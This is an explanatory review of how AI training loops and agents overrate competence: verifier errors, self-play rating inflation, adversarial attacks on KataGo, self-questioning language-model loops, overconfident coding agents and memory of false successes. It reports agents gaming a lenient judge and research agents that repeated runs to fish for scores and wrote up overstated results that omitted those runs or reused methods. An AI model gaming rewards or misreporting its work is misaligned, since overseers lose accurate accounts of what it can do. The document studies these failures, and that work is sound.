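Reward errors do the most harm when a model can learn to cause them. In a study that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions at random, a model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the flips. In another study, researchers built a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. A similar failure arose unintentionally with a language-model judge that tended to reward phrases that introduce reasoning. The model training against it ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its responses.

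A verifier that was accurate before training may not stay accurate. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, whose mistakes were harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a separate, trusted score alongside the reward. Nearly all the training studies they reviewed used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics and rarely above 32 billion parameters, so error rates for larger agents doing long tasks are still largely unmeasured.

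## Self-play: progress against oneself and progress against the world

Board games avoid verifier errors because the rules decide who wins. But when a program such as AlphaZero plays a copy of itself, its win rate doesn't measure its skill, because any program, weak or strong, averages 50% against an exact copy. Developers therefore track progress by playing each new version against older ones. Those results are real, but they can greatly overstate how much the program has improved against other opponents.

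### How wins add up to a rating

The usual measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Turning the formula around gives the rating gap that a score implies:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

In the Elo rating system, a score of 64% implies a gap of 100 points. If ten new versions in a row each score 64% against the version before, the rating rises by about 1,000 points. The Elo formula then predicts that the tenth version would score 99.7% against the original, even if the two have never played each other.

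The prediction comes from multiplying the odds of each match. Ten matches at 16 to 9 give about 315 to 1. This works only if a single number describes how strong a player is against everyone, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the original version plays rock 69% of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. Training produces a version that beats it by favouring paper to the same degree, then one that beats that by favouring scissors, then one that favours rock again, and so on. Each version scores 64% against the one before it.

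| Match | Rating gap from adding up wins | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 against the original | 100 | 64% | 64% |
| Version 2 against the original | 200 | 76% | 36% |
| Version 3 against the original | 300 | 85% | 50% |
| Version 10 against the original | 1,000 | 99.7% | 64% |

Every version scores 50% against an outsider who picks at random, so the program has gained 1,000 points without getting any better. Playing each version against all the earlier ones would reveal this cycle, but not a weakness that all the versions share.

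### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

There were reasons to expect Go programs to escape this problem. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that games like Go contain fewer cycles as players get stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

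An adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from the adversary's own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's weights. It began by playing at random against early versions of KataGo that searched few positions, and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win.

The first adversary trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which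 KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of its games.

By the Elo formula, a 95.7% score puts the adversary about 540 points above KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo would easily beat those amateurs. No set of ratings can fit all three results. Human experts also learned to capture rings and consistently beat several superhuman programs that way, without a computer's help.

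KataGo estimates its chance of winning as it plays, which it learned to do from self-play games. The estimate is therefore the probability of beating an opponent that plays like KataGo. It can be inaccurate against an opponent who steers the game into positions that self-play rarely reaches.

KataGo's strength against opponents who play ordinary Go was real, and the attack does not change those results. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have some weakness, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but the ease of finding one was a surprise.

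How much the weakness matters depends on the opponents. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary players but only 4% against people who know a trick. It wins 98% overall if one opponent in a hundred knows the trick, but about 51.5% if half of them do. A self-play win rate doesn't reflect this difference, because the program plays against a copy of itself that never uses the trick.

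### Three defences that did not hold

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own.

The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, a version of that adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network, which was examining 4,096 positions per move. The developer added positions from the new attack to the training, and the next adversary won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used an attack that didn't involve rings, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for nothing. It won 91% at 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

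For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. With modest search, each new defender usually beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones, so progress in these matches looked steady, with no cycles. The researchers then trained a fresh attacker against the final defender, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. This attacker won 81% of the time at 512 positions per move, again by capturing rings, though of a slightly different shape.

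The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a type developed for images, with a transformer. Ring attacks beat that version too. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the likely remaining cause is self-play, because training against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way does little to encourage exploration. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not test it by training a program against more varied opponents.

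### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can play a similar game by setting problems for a copy of itself. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, split one model into a challenger and a solver and trained them in turn on mathematics:

1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. The share of answers that match it, p, stands in for the solver's success rate.
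3. The challenger trains on a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition.
4. The updated challenger writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
5. The solver trains on the remaining questions, with a reward for matching the pseudo-label, and the loop starts again.

The challenger receives a reward of 1 for a question if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. The 50% target makes sense for training because the solver learns by comparing rewarded answers with unrewarded ones, and an even split gives it the most to compare.

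The same target makes the solver's score nearly useless as a measure of ability. We can treat each question as an opponent with an Elo rating. If the solver and the questions both gain 400 points, the solver still gets half of them right. It also scores 50% if it loses 400 points and the challenger responds with questions rated 400 points lower. On a fixed set of questions that it used to get right half the time, the solver would now score 91% in the first case and 9% in the second.

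Something close to the first case happened in *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which runs the same kind of loop on questions about images. Both papers used an outside model to generate reference answers, GPT-4o for R-Zero and ChatGLM-Flash for VisPlay.

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero: accuracy on the current round's questions | – | 59% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
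| R-Zero: accuracy on the first round's questions | 48% | 59% | 57% | 61% |
| R-Zero: pseudo-labels that were correct | – | 79% | 69% | 63% |
| VisPlay: accuracy on the current round's questions | – | 44% | 44% | 45% |
| VisPlay: accuracy on the first round's questions | 39% | 44% | 45.5% | 49% |
| VisPlay: pseudo-labels that were correct | – | 72% | 65% | 61% |

VisPlay's and R-Zero's models both improved by 10 points or more on the first round's questions over the whole period. Judged only on each round's own questions, VisPlay's model seems not to improve and R-Zero's seems to get worse. Each set had about 200 questions or images, so changes of a few points between rounds could be chance.

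A steady difficulty level can also hide decline. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds. The solver's average on seven external mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten. The filter selected questions of middling agreement in every round, so the training questions would have looked suitably hard throughout.

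### Why the labels get worse

Harder problems make the solver's majority answer less reliable, and the challenger earns more reward for those problems. If five of ten answers agree, the challenger earns the full reward whether the other five all differ or all agree on a second answer. In the first case the leading answer is well ahead, but in the second the two answers are tied and the choice of pseudo-label is arbitrary. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) adds a filter that compares the two leading answers and drops questions where the vote is too close, because their labels can change from one sample to the next.

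Other questions have no right answer because they omit a condition or contradict themselves. These also split the vote, so the 50% target favours them. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check R-Zero's questions, and it judged 76.5% valid in round one and 39.5% in round five. Huang and colleagues had expected the agreement filter to remove ambiguous questions, but by round five it was doing the opposite, and only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid.

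To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on 1,273 questions each. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. The copy trained on the repaired questions scored 49.9% on the outside tests, and the other copy scored 46.5%. By round ten of the full loop, only 2% of R-Zero's majority answers were correct, even on valid questions.

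The questions also became repetitive. In round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the training questions. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, and it had split the most common type into 22 separate groups. A success rate over thousands of such questions mostly measures a handful of skills, however precise it looks. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds that R-Zero compares questions only within the current batch, so a challenger can return to old types in later rounds. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found that R-Zero's later questions were harder mainly because they were longer, not because they required deeper reasoning.

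Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to recognize invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. The solver's judgments then help decide the challenger's reward. After ten rounds, R-Quest reached 51.9% on the outside tests, and at least 94% of its questions had been valid since round four. But its majority answers were correct on only 55% of valid questions. The loop kept improving the model, but its labels would have been a poor basis for measuring the result.

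### Loops with a checked answer

In Absolute Zero, a system from Zhao and colleagues, a model invents coding problems and Python supplies the answers, so the problems can get harder without the labels getting worse. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how the interpreter also checks each proposed problem before the model trains on it, which removes many of the invalid ones.

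Yu and colleagues compared several loops by their average score on nine outside tests of mathematics and general reasoning. SPICE writes questions about documents and takes the answers from them. Their own method, R-Few, adds a small set of human-written examples to R-Zero. These examples guide the challenger and are added to the solver's training data.

| Loop | Source of the answers | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
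|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | majority vote, plus about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |

R-Zero did slightly better than Absolute Zero despite its unreliable labels, so checking answers doesn't guarantee a bigger improvement. The comparison is loose, because Absolute Zero trained on code while the tests were mostly mathematics and general knowledge, and because Yu and colleagues took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper. Checking does make a large difference when measuring competence, since Absolute Zero's success rate counts correct answers, though only on problems its proposer chose, while R-Zero's counts answers that agree with each other.

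Running code can't verify the answers to open-ended tasks such as essay writing. For these tasks, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, added a judge model to the challenger and solver and kept training it on pairs of answers. To avoid relying on the judge's own scores, they labelled one answer in each pair as better based on how the models had produced it. They assumed that the solver's answer beats the challenger's, because only the solver trains to answer well, and that an answer assembled from smaller subtasks beats one written in a single attempt.

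They then asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer in each pair was better, showing it both orders and dropping ties. It agreed with 87.9% of the first kind of label at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became hard for both models. It agreed with only 21.1% of the second kind in the first iteration, so nearly four in five of those labels trained the judge to prefer the answer Opus rated worse. Agreement on the second kind passed 50% in the fourth iteration, once the solver could handle the subtasks, and later reached 70% to 80%.

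J-Zero's scores on outside tests nevertheless rose through all ten iterations, and it did better than a version with a frozen judge. The two kinds of label were strong at different stages, which may be why the early errors did so little damage. The judge also started as an existing reward model, so the loop began with some outside information. Claude's verdicts are not human ones either, but they were independent enough to reveal an assumption that was wrong for three iterations.

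### Opponents and tests from outside the loop

Game developers can measure progress by playing every new version against a fixed group of outside opponents, such as human players and programs trained differently. This gives an uninflated estimate of strength against similar opponents. To learn about the worst case, they also need an attacker trained against the final version, as in both Go studies. A successful attack proves that the program is at least that vulnerable, but a failed one proves much less because the next attacker may find a weakness the first one missed.

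The equivalent for language models is a fixed set of problems with answers from outside the loop. Every decline described here showed up on such a set. Without one, a developer could easily run the loop for too long. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) warns that a loop can drift back to problems the model has already mastered, so that pass rates stay high while the gains disappear.

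Outside tests also have errors. Three of these studies measured the same untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same seven mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues reported a score of 42.6%, Chu and colleagues 44.3%, and Li and colleagues 46.2%, presumably because they ran or marked the tests differently. This 3.6-point spread is larger than the 3-point gain that Li and colleagues measured for R-Zero at its peak, so scores are comparable only within a single study. Researchers also tend to report whichever round scored best on the tests, which brings back the optimizer's curse.

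## Language agents that judge and remember their own work

Self-play loops such as R-Zero change a model's weights, but a language agent can overrate itself while its weights stay fixed. A language agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a code editor or a database. It finishes a task, reviews the result and judges that it succeeded. If its software saves that judgment in a memory, the agent may read it during later tasks and treat it as established. Developers can also use such judgments as training rewards, but when the weights are fixed, they affect the agent only through the text it reads.

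### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions average 107 lines of changes across four files. Other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages. These estimating agents could read files but not run code or tests.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
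|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reading the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After reading it with orders to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates fell as the work went on, but by about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on tasks it failed. A user who stopped every run with falling confidence would therefore also stop many that would have succeeded. Claude's average estimate was even too low three-quarters of the way through. The estimates rose again when a reviewer saw a finished patch.

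Reading the patch did not help reviewers tell good patches from bad ones. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work began than after it, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The estimated chance of success beforehand was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in the browser's engine. A reviewer who saw the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

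Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. On a one-line fix to a library catalogue's search, the ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and gave it 25%. The patch failed. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so simple rescaling would have helped just as much. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on broken patches than on working ones, but again the difference could be chance. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

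Asking a different model for a second opinion would not have helped much either. Before the work started, all three models predicted the same result, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Learning from real failures

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent lowers its estimates when it sees its own failures. They used the coding contracts described earlier, about half of which each model could complete. Over 512 sequences, they told the model after each accepted contract whether it had succeeded, and all of that history stayed in the conversation.

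Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many offers as before, and its earnings stayed near zero. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% at the end, so a record of real failures made some models less overconfident but did not fully correct any of them.

Sonnet 3.5 became no better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones. Turning down contracts at random would have left its average profit at zero, so the gain came from acting more cautiously on its existing ranking of the contracts. The researchers switched off the reasoning models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

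Ten models also estimated their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so their ranking of tasks by likely success improved at first, then fell below its starting level. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

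This seems to conflict with the falling estimates in the previous study. The reason may be that Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues gave the unfinished work to a separate agent. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies whether that explains the difference.

### Overconfidence of unknown origin

Neither study shows that training on generated data caused the overconfidence, because both tested finished models without varying their training. To test this, researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on generated experience, as in the self-training experiments with Qwen3-1.7B.

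Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues come somewhat closer by comparing six models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, tuning raised accuracy by about 4 points but also raised the average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. They also cite earlier work that identifies instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of poor calibration. But instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, and their experiment does not separate them.

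### The same answer under another name

Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. In the ownership test described earlier, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each answer in either the model's own turn or the user's. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the word "true", a percentage it stated, and its choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

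| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer | ECE, model's own answer | ECE, same answer from user | ECE before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Verbal phrase | 27 points | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8, 11 and 22 points, and the bias also appeared on mathematics problems and questions without answer options. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, for example "your answer" instead of "the answer", so position in the conversation may not explain the whole effect.

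Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model assumes it must have had a reason to give any answer that appears in its own turn. This resembles the case of the model that wrote "Maxwell" and then continued as though Maxwell were correct. Here the assumption was false, because the researchers had inserted the answers themselves. Moving an answer into the user's turn removes that cue. On average, the models then became less confident, whereas a tendency to flatter the user would have made them more confident.

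The proposed remedy is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how sure it is. This needs no retraining, and it improves calibration because the models were far too confident and relabelling lowers their confidence.

Much of the error remains after relabelling. Each question had four options and one correct answer, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 198% to 315% for "own" answers and 135% to 243% for relabelled ones. The study also did not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the relabelled figures separate right answers from wrong ones. There are signs of some improvement, since certain wrong answers received almost no confidence as the user's but up to 60% as the model's own. Relabelling also cannot supply missing knowledge, so a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably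 still assign high confidence to that answer when it is labelled as the user's.

Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents were badly overconfident even when reviewing patches written by other agents, with no earlier turn of their own to defend. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own model's patches an average confidence of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both may have rated GPT's patches higher partly because they were better, since GPT solved more of the full set of tasks. Every combination of reviewer and patch author was overconfident, so favouritism can't be the main explanation.

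### One false success in memory

When an agent misjudges its own work, the damage is limited if it doesn't store the judgment. But many agents store finished tasks and retrieve the ones most similar to the current task as examples.

A hypothetical agent answers questions about the warehouse's records by writing database queries. A manager asks how many wrapped boxes left the building in March. The agent counts the boxes that have a printed shipping label, though some of those never left. The query runs without an error and returns a plausible number. The agent checks it, sees nothing wrong, and stores the question and the query as a success.

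In May the manager asks about April. The agent finds the March record, copies the query and changes the dates. The answer is wrong for the same reason as the March one, and the agent approves it on the same grounds. By July, a search for similar tasks returns several copies of this one mistake, which nobody ever compared with the loading dock's records. Because the copies agree, they look like repeated confirmation.

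Suppose the agent approves 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If it answers 60% of questions correctly, it records a success rate of 0.95 × 60% + 0.70 × 40% = 85%. If the bad examples then lower its true rate to 20%, it records 75%. An engineer reading the log would see a drop of only 10 points, when the true rate had dropped by 40.

### How errors spread through stored examples

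In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this process in three agents built mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for what to store.

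| Success rate | Store nothing new | Store everything | Store what a language model approves | Store what matches the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 17% | 13% | 31% | 39% |
| Driving | 41% | 32% | 37% | 51% |
| Network attacks | 60% | 60% | 61% | 63% |

Storing everything never helped, and it clearly hurt the health-records and driving agents. Storing only confirmed results worked best in all three cases. The agents tended to copy stored outputs, which is useful when those outputs are right. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored output.

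The sizes of the memories also show how lenient the language-model judge was. It approved about 74% of the health-records answers, although only 31% were correct. Even if it approved every correct answer, more than half of the answers it added to memory must have been wrong. It also approved 49% of the driving attempts when only 37% succeeded, and 82% of the network verdicts when only 61% were correct. Using the approval rate as a success rate would have overestimated all three agents' performance by 12 to 43 percentage points.

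Yet the health-records agent did almost twice as well with this flawed memory as with no new examples. A memory full of false successes can still improve an agent's work, even while making that work look much better than it is.

To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and it immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, or whatever the judge approved, it fell further behind this corrected version over time, as new mistakes entered the memory and served as examples. When it stored only confirmed results, the gap closed.

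Removing bad examples later also requires a reliable judge. The researchers tried deleting examples that had led to poor results on later tasks. When they used correct answers to identify the poor results, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63% to 68%. When they used the language model's judgment instead, accuracy fell from 61% to 53%, apparently because the model also discarded good examples.

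### True outcomes and wrong lessons

An agent's explanation of an outcome can be wrong even when the outcome itself is confirmed. Many systems store short lessons instead of full records, and a log containing only "success" does not show which of fifty actions mattered.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, gave an agent lessons from earlier runs that the benchmarks had scored as successes or failures. They examined 355 cases in which the agent failed with a memory although it had solved the same task in all three attempts without one. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of all cases, and in the rest of the 52% the agent misused it, applied it to the wrong situation or overlooked a better one. One wrong lesson was that a household task was finished once an object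 stood beside a lit lamp, which was contradicted by the run the lesson came from.

The other 48% of the failures had no visible link to memory. Agents vary from run to run. When the researchers reran this one without a memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Researchers who compared results on single tasks before and after adding memory would therefore attribute a good deal of ordinary variation to memory.

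An agent can also relearn a deleted lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes what the agent does, and the agent then derives the same lesson from the record of what it did. Deleting the lesson leaves that record in place. If an engineer in the warehouse example deleted the stored rule "count printed labels", the agent could relearn it from months of past queries that count printed labels.

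One agent keeps its runs and their outcomes, works out guidance for each new task, and discards the guidance afterwards. Across three models and three sets of tasks, it succeeded 59.9% of the time. Agents that stored only runs succeeded 53.5% of the time, and those that stored only lessons 49.0%. Agents that stored both succeeded 49.3% of the time, so adding lessons to the runs lowered the success rate on average.

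The agent that discarded its guidance also had a better way of choosing what guidance to write, so the researchers ran a closer comparison in which the only intended difference was whether the agent kept the guidance. Discarding it helped in all four settings, by 3 to 28 points. Llama 4 Scout gained the most on household tasks, succeeding 54.7% of the time without stored guidance and 26.7% with it. These results fit the proposed cycle but don't prove it, because stored lessons can also do harm when the agent retrieves them for the wrong task. Faulty actions in the stored runs can still mislead the agent.

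Both studies show that stored interpretations can damage performance, but neither asked the agents how confident they were. The effect on a competence estimate depends on who records the outcomes. If the benchmark records them, the success rate stays accurate even as the lessons get worse, but the damage may not show up in the agent's own records, as in the warehouse example.

Lee and colleagues mention three systems that check experience before or after storing it. PREPING validates its self-generated practice runs before storing them, SkillOpt accepts a change to a skill only after testing it on held-out tasks, and ReMe revises or removes memories according to how useful they later prove. These checks are only as reliable as the judge that performs them, as the driving and network agents showed. Lee and colleagues' own system lets the agent look up the run behind a lesson before relying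 on it, an ability that depends on how developers design the records. With that access, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had only the lessons.

### Write-ups that overstate results

An agent can also overstate real results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent human method the agents had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, and their experiments were actual training runs.

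Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the evaluators accounted for its slower training and excluded out-of-scope improvements.

Both agents reported more than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a good score. Every score came from a real run, but the best one was a biased estimate of how good the method was, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

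Readers can correct for this only if they know about the other runs. Fable 5's write-up included only a brief mention of them, for some of its measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

Unlike a reviewer who sincerely misjudges a patch, both agents recognized in their transcripts that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the reason, better calibration alone would not fix it, because an agent can hold an accurate estimate and still report a higher one.

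Newer models whose training data probably included the human method also misdescribed their work. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that method, but its write-up did not mention this. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main new idea, though that change contributed little to its score.

Agents can also misjudge whether a whole project has succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors clearly rejected both results. One recurring fault was poor judgment about what is good enough to publish. Two projects are a small sample, though a second model running in different software failed in the same ways.

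## Recording where each piece of experience came from

The agent that approved its own database queries stored many successes that nobody had checked, and its records didn't show which ones those were. A result's source is easiest to record when the result enters the log. A provenance label added then lets engineers use generated experience for practice without counting it as evidence of competence.

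### The fields of a record

For the warehouse robot, two log entries might look like this:

| Field | A real grasp | An imagined grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Item number | 7 | 431 |
| Source of the task | the day's orders | photograph from item 7 |
| Source of the consequences | the physical bin | world model 3 |
| Source of the verdict | scale under the belt | world model 3 |
| Acting version | policy 7 | policy 7 |
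| Time | 4 May, 10:12 | 4 May, 23:40 |
| Real records behind it | none needed | item 7 and the recordings that trained world model 3 |

Task, consequences and verdict have separate fields because a single "real" or "synthetic" label would hide mixed cases. If the robot lifts an actual box but uses its own gripper signal to judge whether the lift worked, the consequences are real but the verdict is its own. The log needs a field for the acting version because it also holds lifts by older policies and by people who guided the arm by hand. If the scale gave false readings for a week, the last field lets engineers find every world model trained on those readings and every rollout those models produced.

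The following pseudocode lets every item train the policy but updates the competence counter only from real outcomes:

```
for each finished attempt x:
    add x to the policy's training data

    if x.consequences are real
       and x.verdict is independent of the agent
       and x.item_number is not in counted:

        add x.item_number to counted
        key = (x.acting_version, x.task_source)
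        if x.succeeded: successes[key] += 1
        else:           failures[key]  += 1
```

"Real" here means the environment where the agent will work, or exact rules that define the task, as when Python runs a program. The key separates the day's orders from practice problems the robot invents, because success on one may be weak evidence of success on the other.

After the ten real grasps, the counter for policy 7 shows six successes and four failures. The 990 rollouts go into the training data but don't change the counter. Suppose training on all 1,000 attempts produces policy 8, which presses boxes against the side of the bin. Its counter starts at zero. It makes five real grasps, and the gripper signals a hold each time, but the scale registers only four boxes, so the counter shows four successes and one failure. An engineer then guides the arm through 20 more lifts. The policy can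 learn from these lifts, but their acting version is recorded as "person", so they don't count toward the robot's record.

### Separate buffers and lineage in existing systems

Reinforcement-learning systems already keep part of this record. MBPO (Janner and colleagues) stores real and imagined steps in separate data sets and trains its world model only on the real one. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the mix of real and imagined data during training instead of fixing it, which substantially improved long-term learning. Dyna-Q+ also records how long it has been since the agent last tried each action in the real environment, but uses this only to guide exploration. A competence estimate needs more than separate real and imagined data sets, because the real one also contains attempts by earlier versions of the policy.

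GroundedDream, the world-model method described earlier, also keeps the success judgments used for training separate from those used for evaluation. In training, a classifier judges imagined attempts and supplies the rewards. In a check on 500 attempts, the classifier labeled 24 failures as successes and 8 successes as failures, so it estimated a success rate of 58.4%, compared with 55.2% from the simulator's own signal. Liu and colleagues get their final success counts by running the policy in the simulator or on the robot, so the classifier's bias does not directly affect those counts.

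Synthetic data sets need similar records. Developers who cap the synthetic share of each batch, as in WorldSample, must know which items are synthetic. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard provides a common vocabulary for recording what data was derived from and who or what produced it.

Agent memories can use the same kind of lineage. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that remember whether software passed a security check. A library might pass because a component it uses passed, and that component might rely on a signing key. If someone later revokes the key, the announcement will name only the key, so an agent that looks up the library will find a verdict that was true when written and publish software that would now fail.

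The Tether system adds a field to each verdict listing the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, Tether withdraws any passing verdict if something it depends on has failed or has a newer version. In simulated histories, an agent with ordinary memory published 62% of the objects whose failure came from something upstream. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. The method relies on detecting the dependencies. When users mentioned them in different conversations from the verdicts, the share of these objects that the agent published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

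### Provenance in self-assessment

*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to building a competence estimate from such records. Before a robot relies on a world model's prediction, the software registers it as a claim, for example that a pushed object will end up inside a certain region. When the object is next visible to the camera, the software marks the claim right or wrong. It counts right and wrong claims by operating condition, region and how far ahead the prediction was made, and widens the group until it contains at least 25 results. The robot relies on a new prediction only if its estimated chance of being right is high enough. Otherwise, the robot shortens the plan or takes another look.

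On manipulation tasks, this cut the failure rate among the predictions the robot used by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7), compared with refusing the same number at random. On a physical arm, Li and colleagues could reconstruct all 1,062 uses of a prediction from the log. But the record measures the world model's reliability rather than the robot's competence, since a robot with a perfect world model could still drop boxes.

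Two other proposals deal with competence itself. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) estimates each agent's competence at each skill from outcomes the environment has checked, so that a coordinating program can choose between agents. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) describes an agent whose capability estimates come from benchmark and task results, but reports no implementation.

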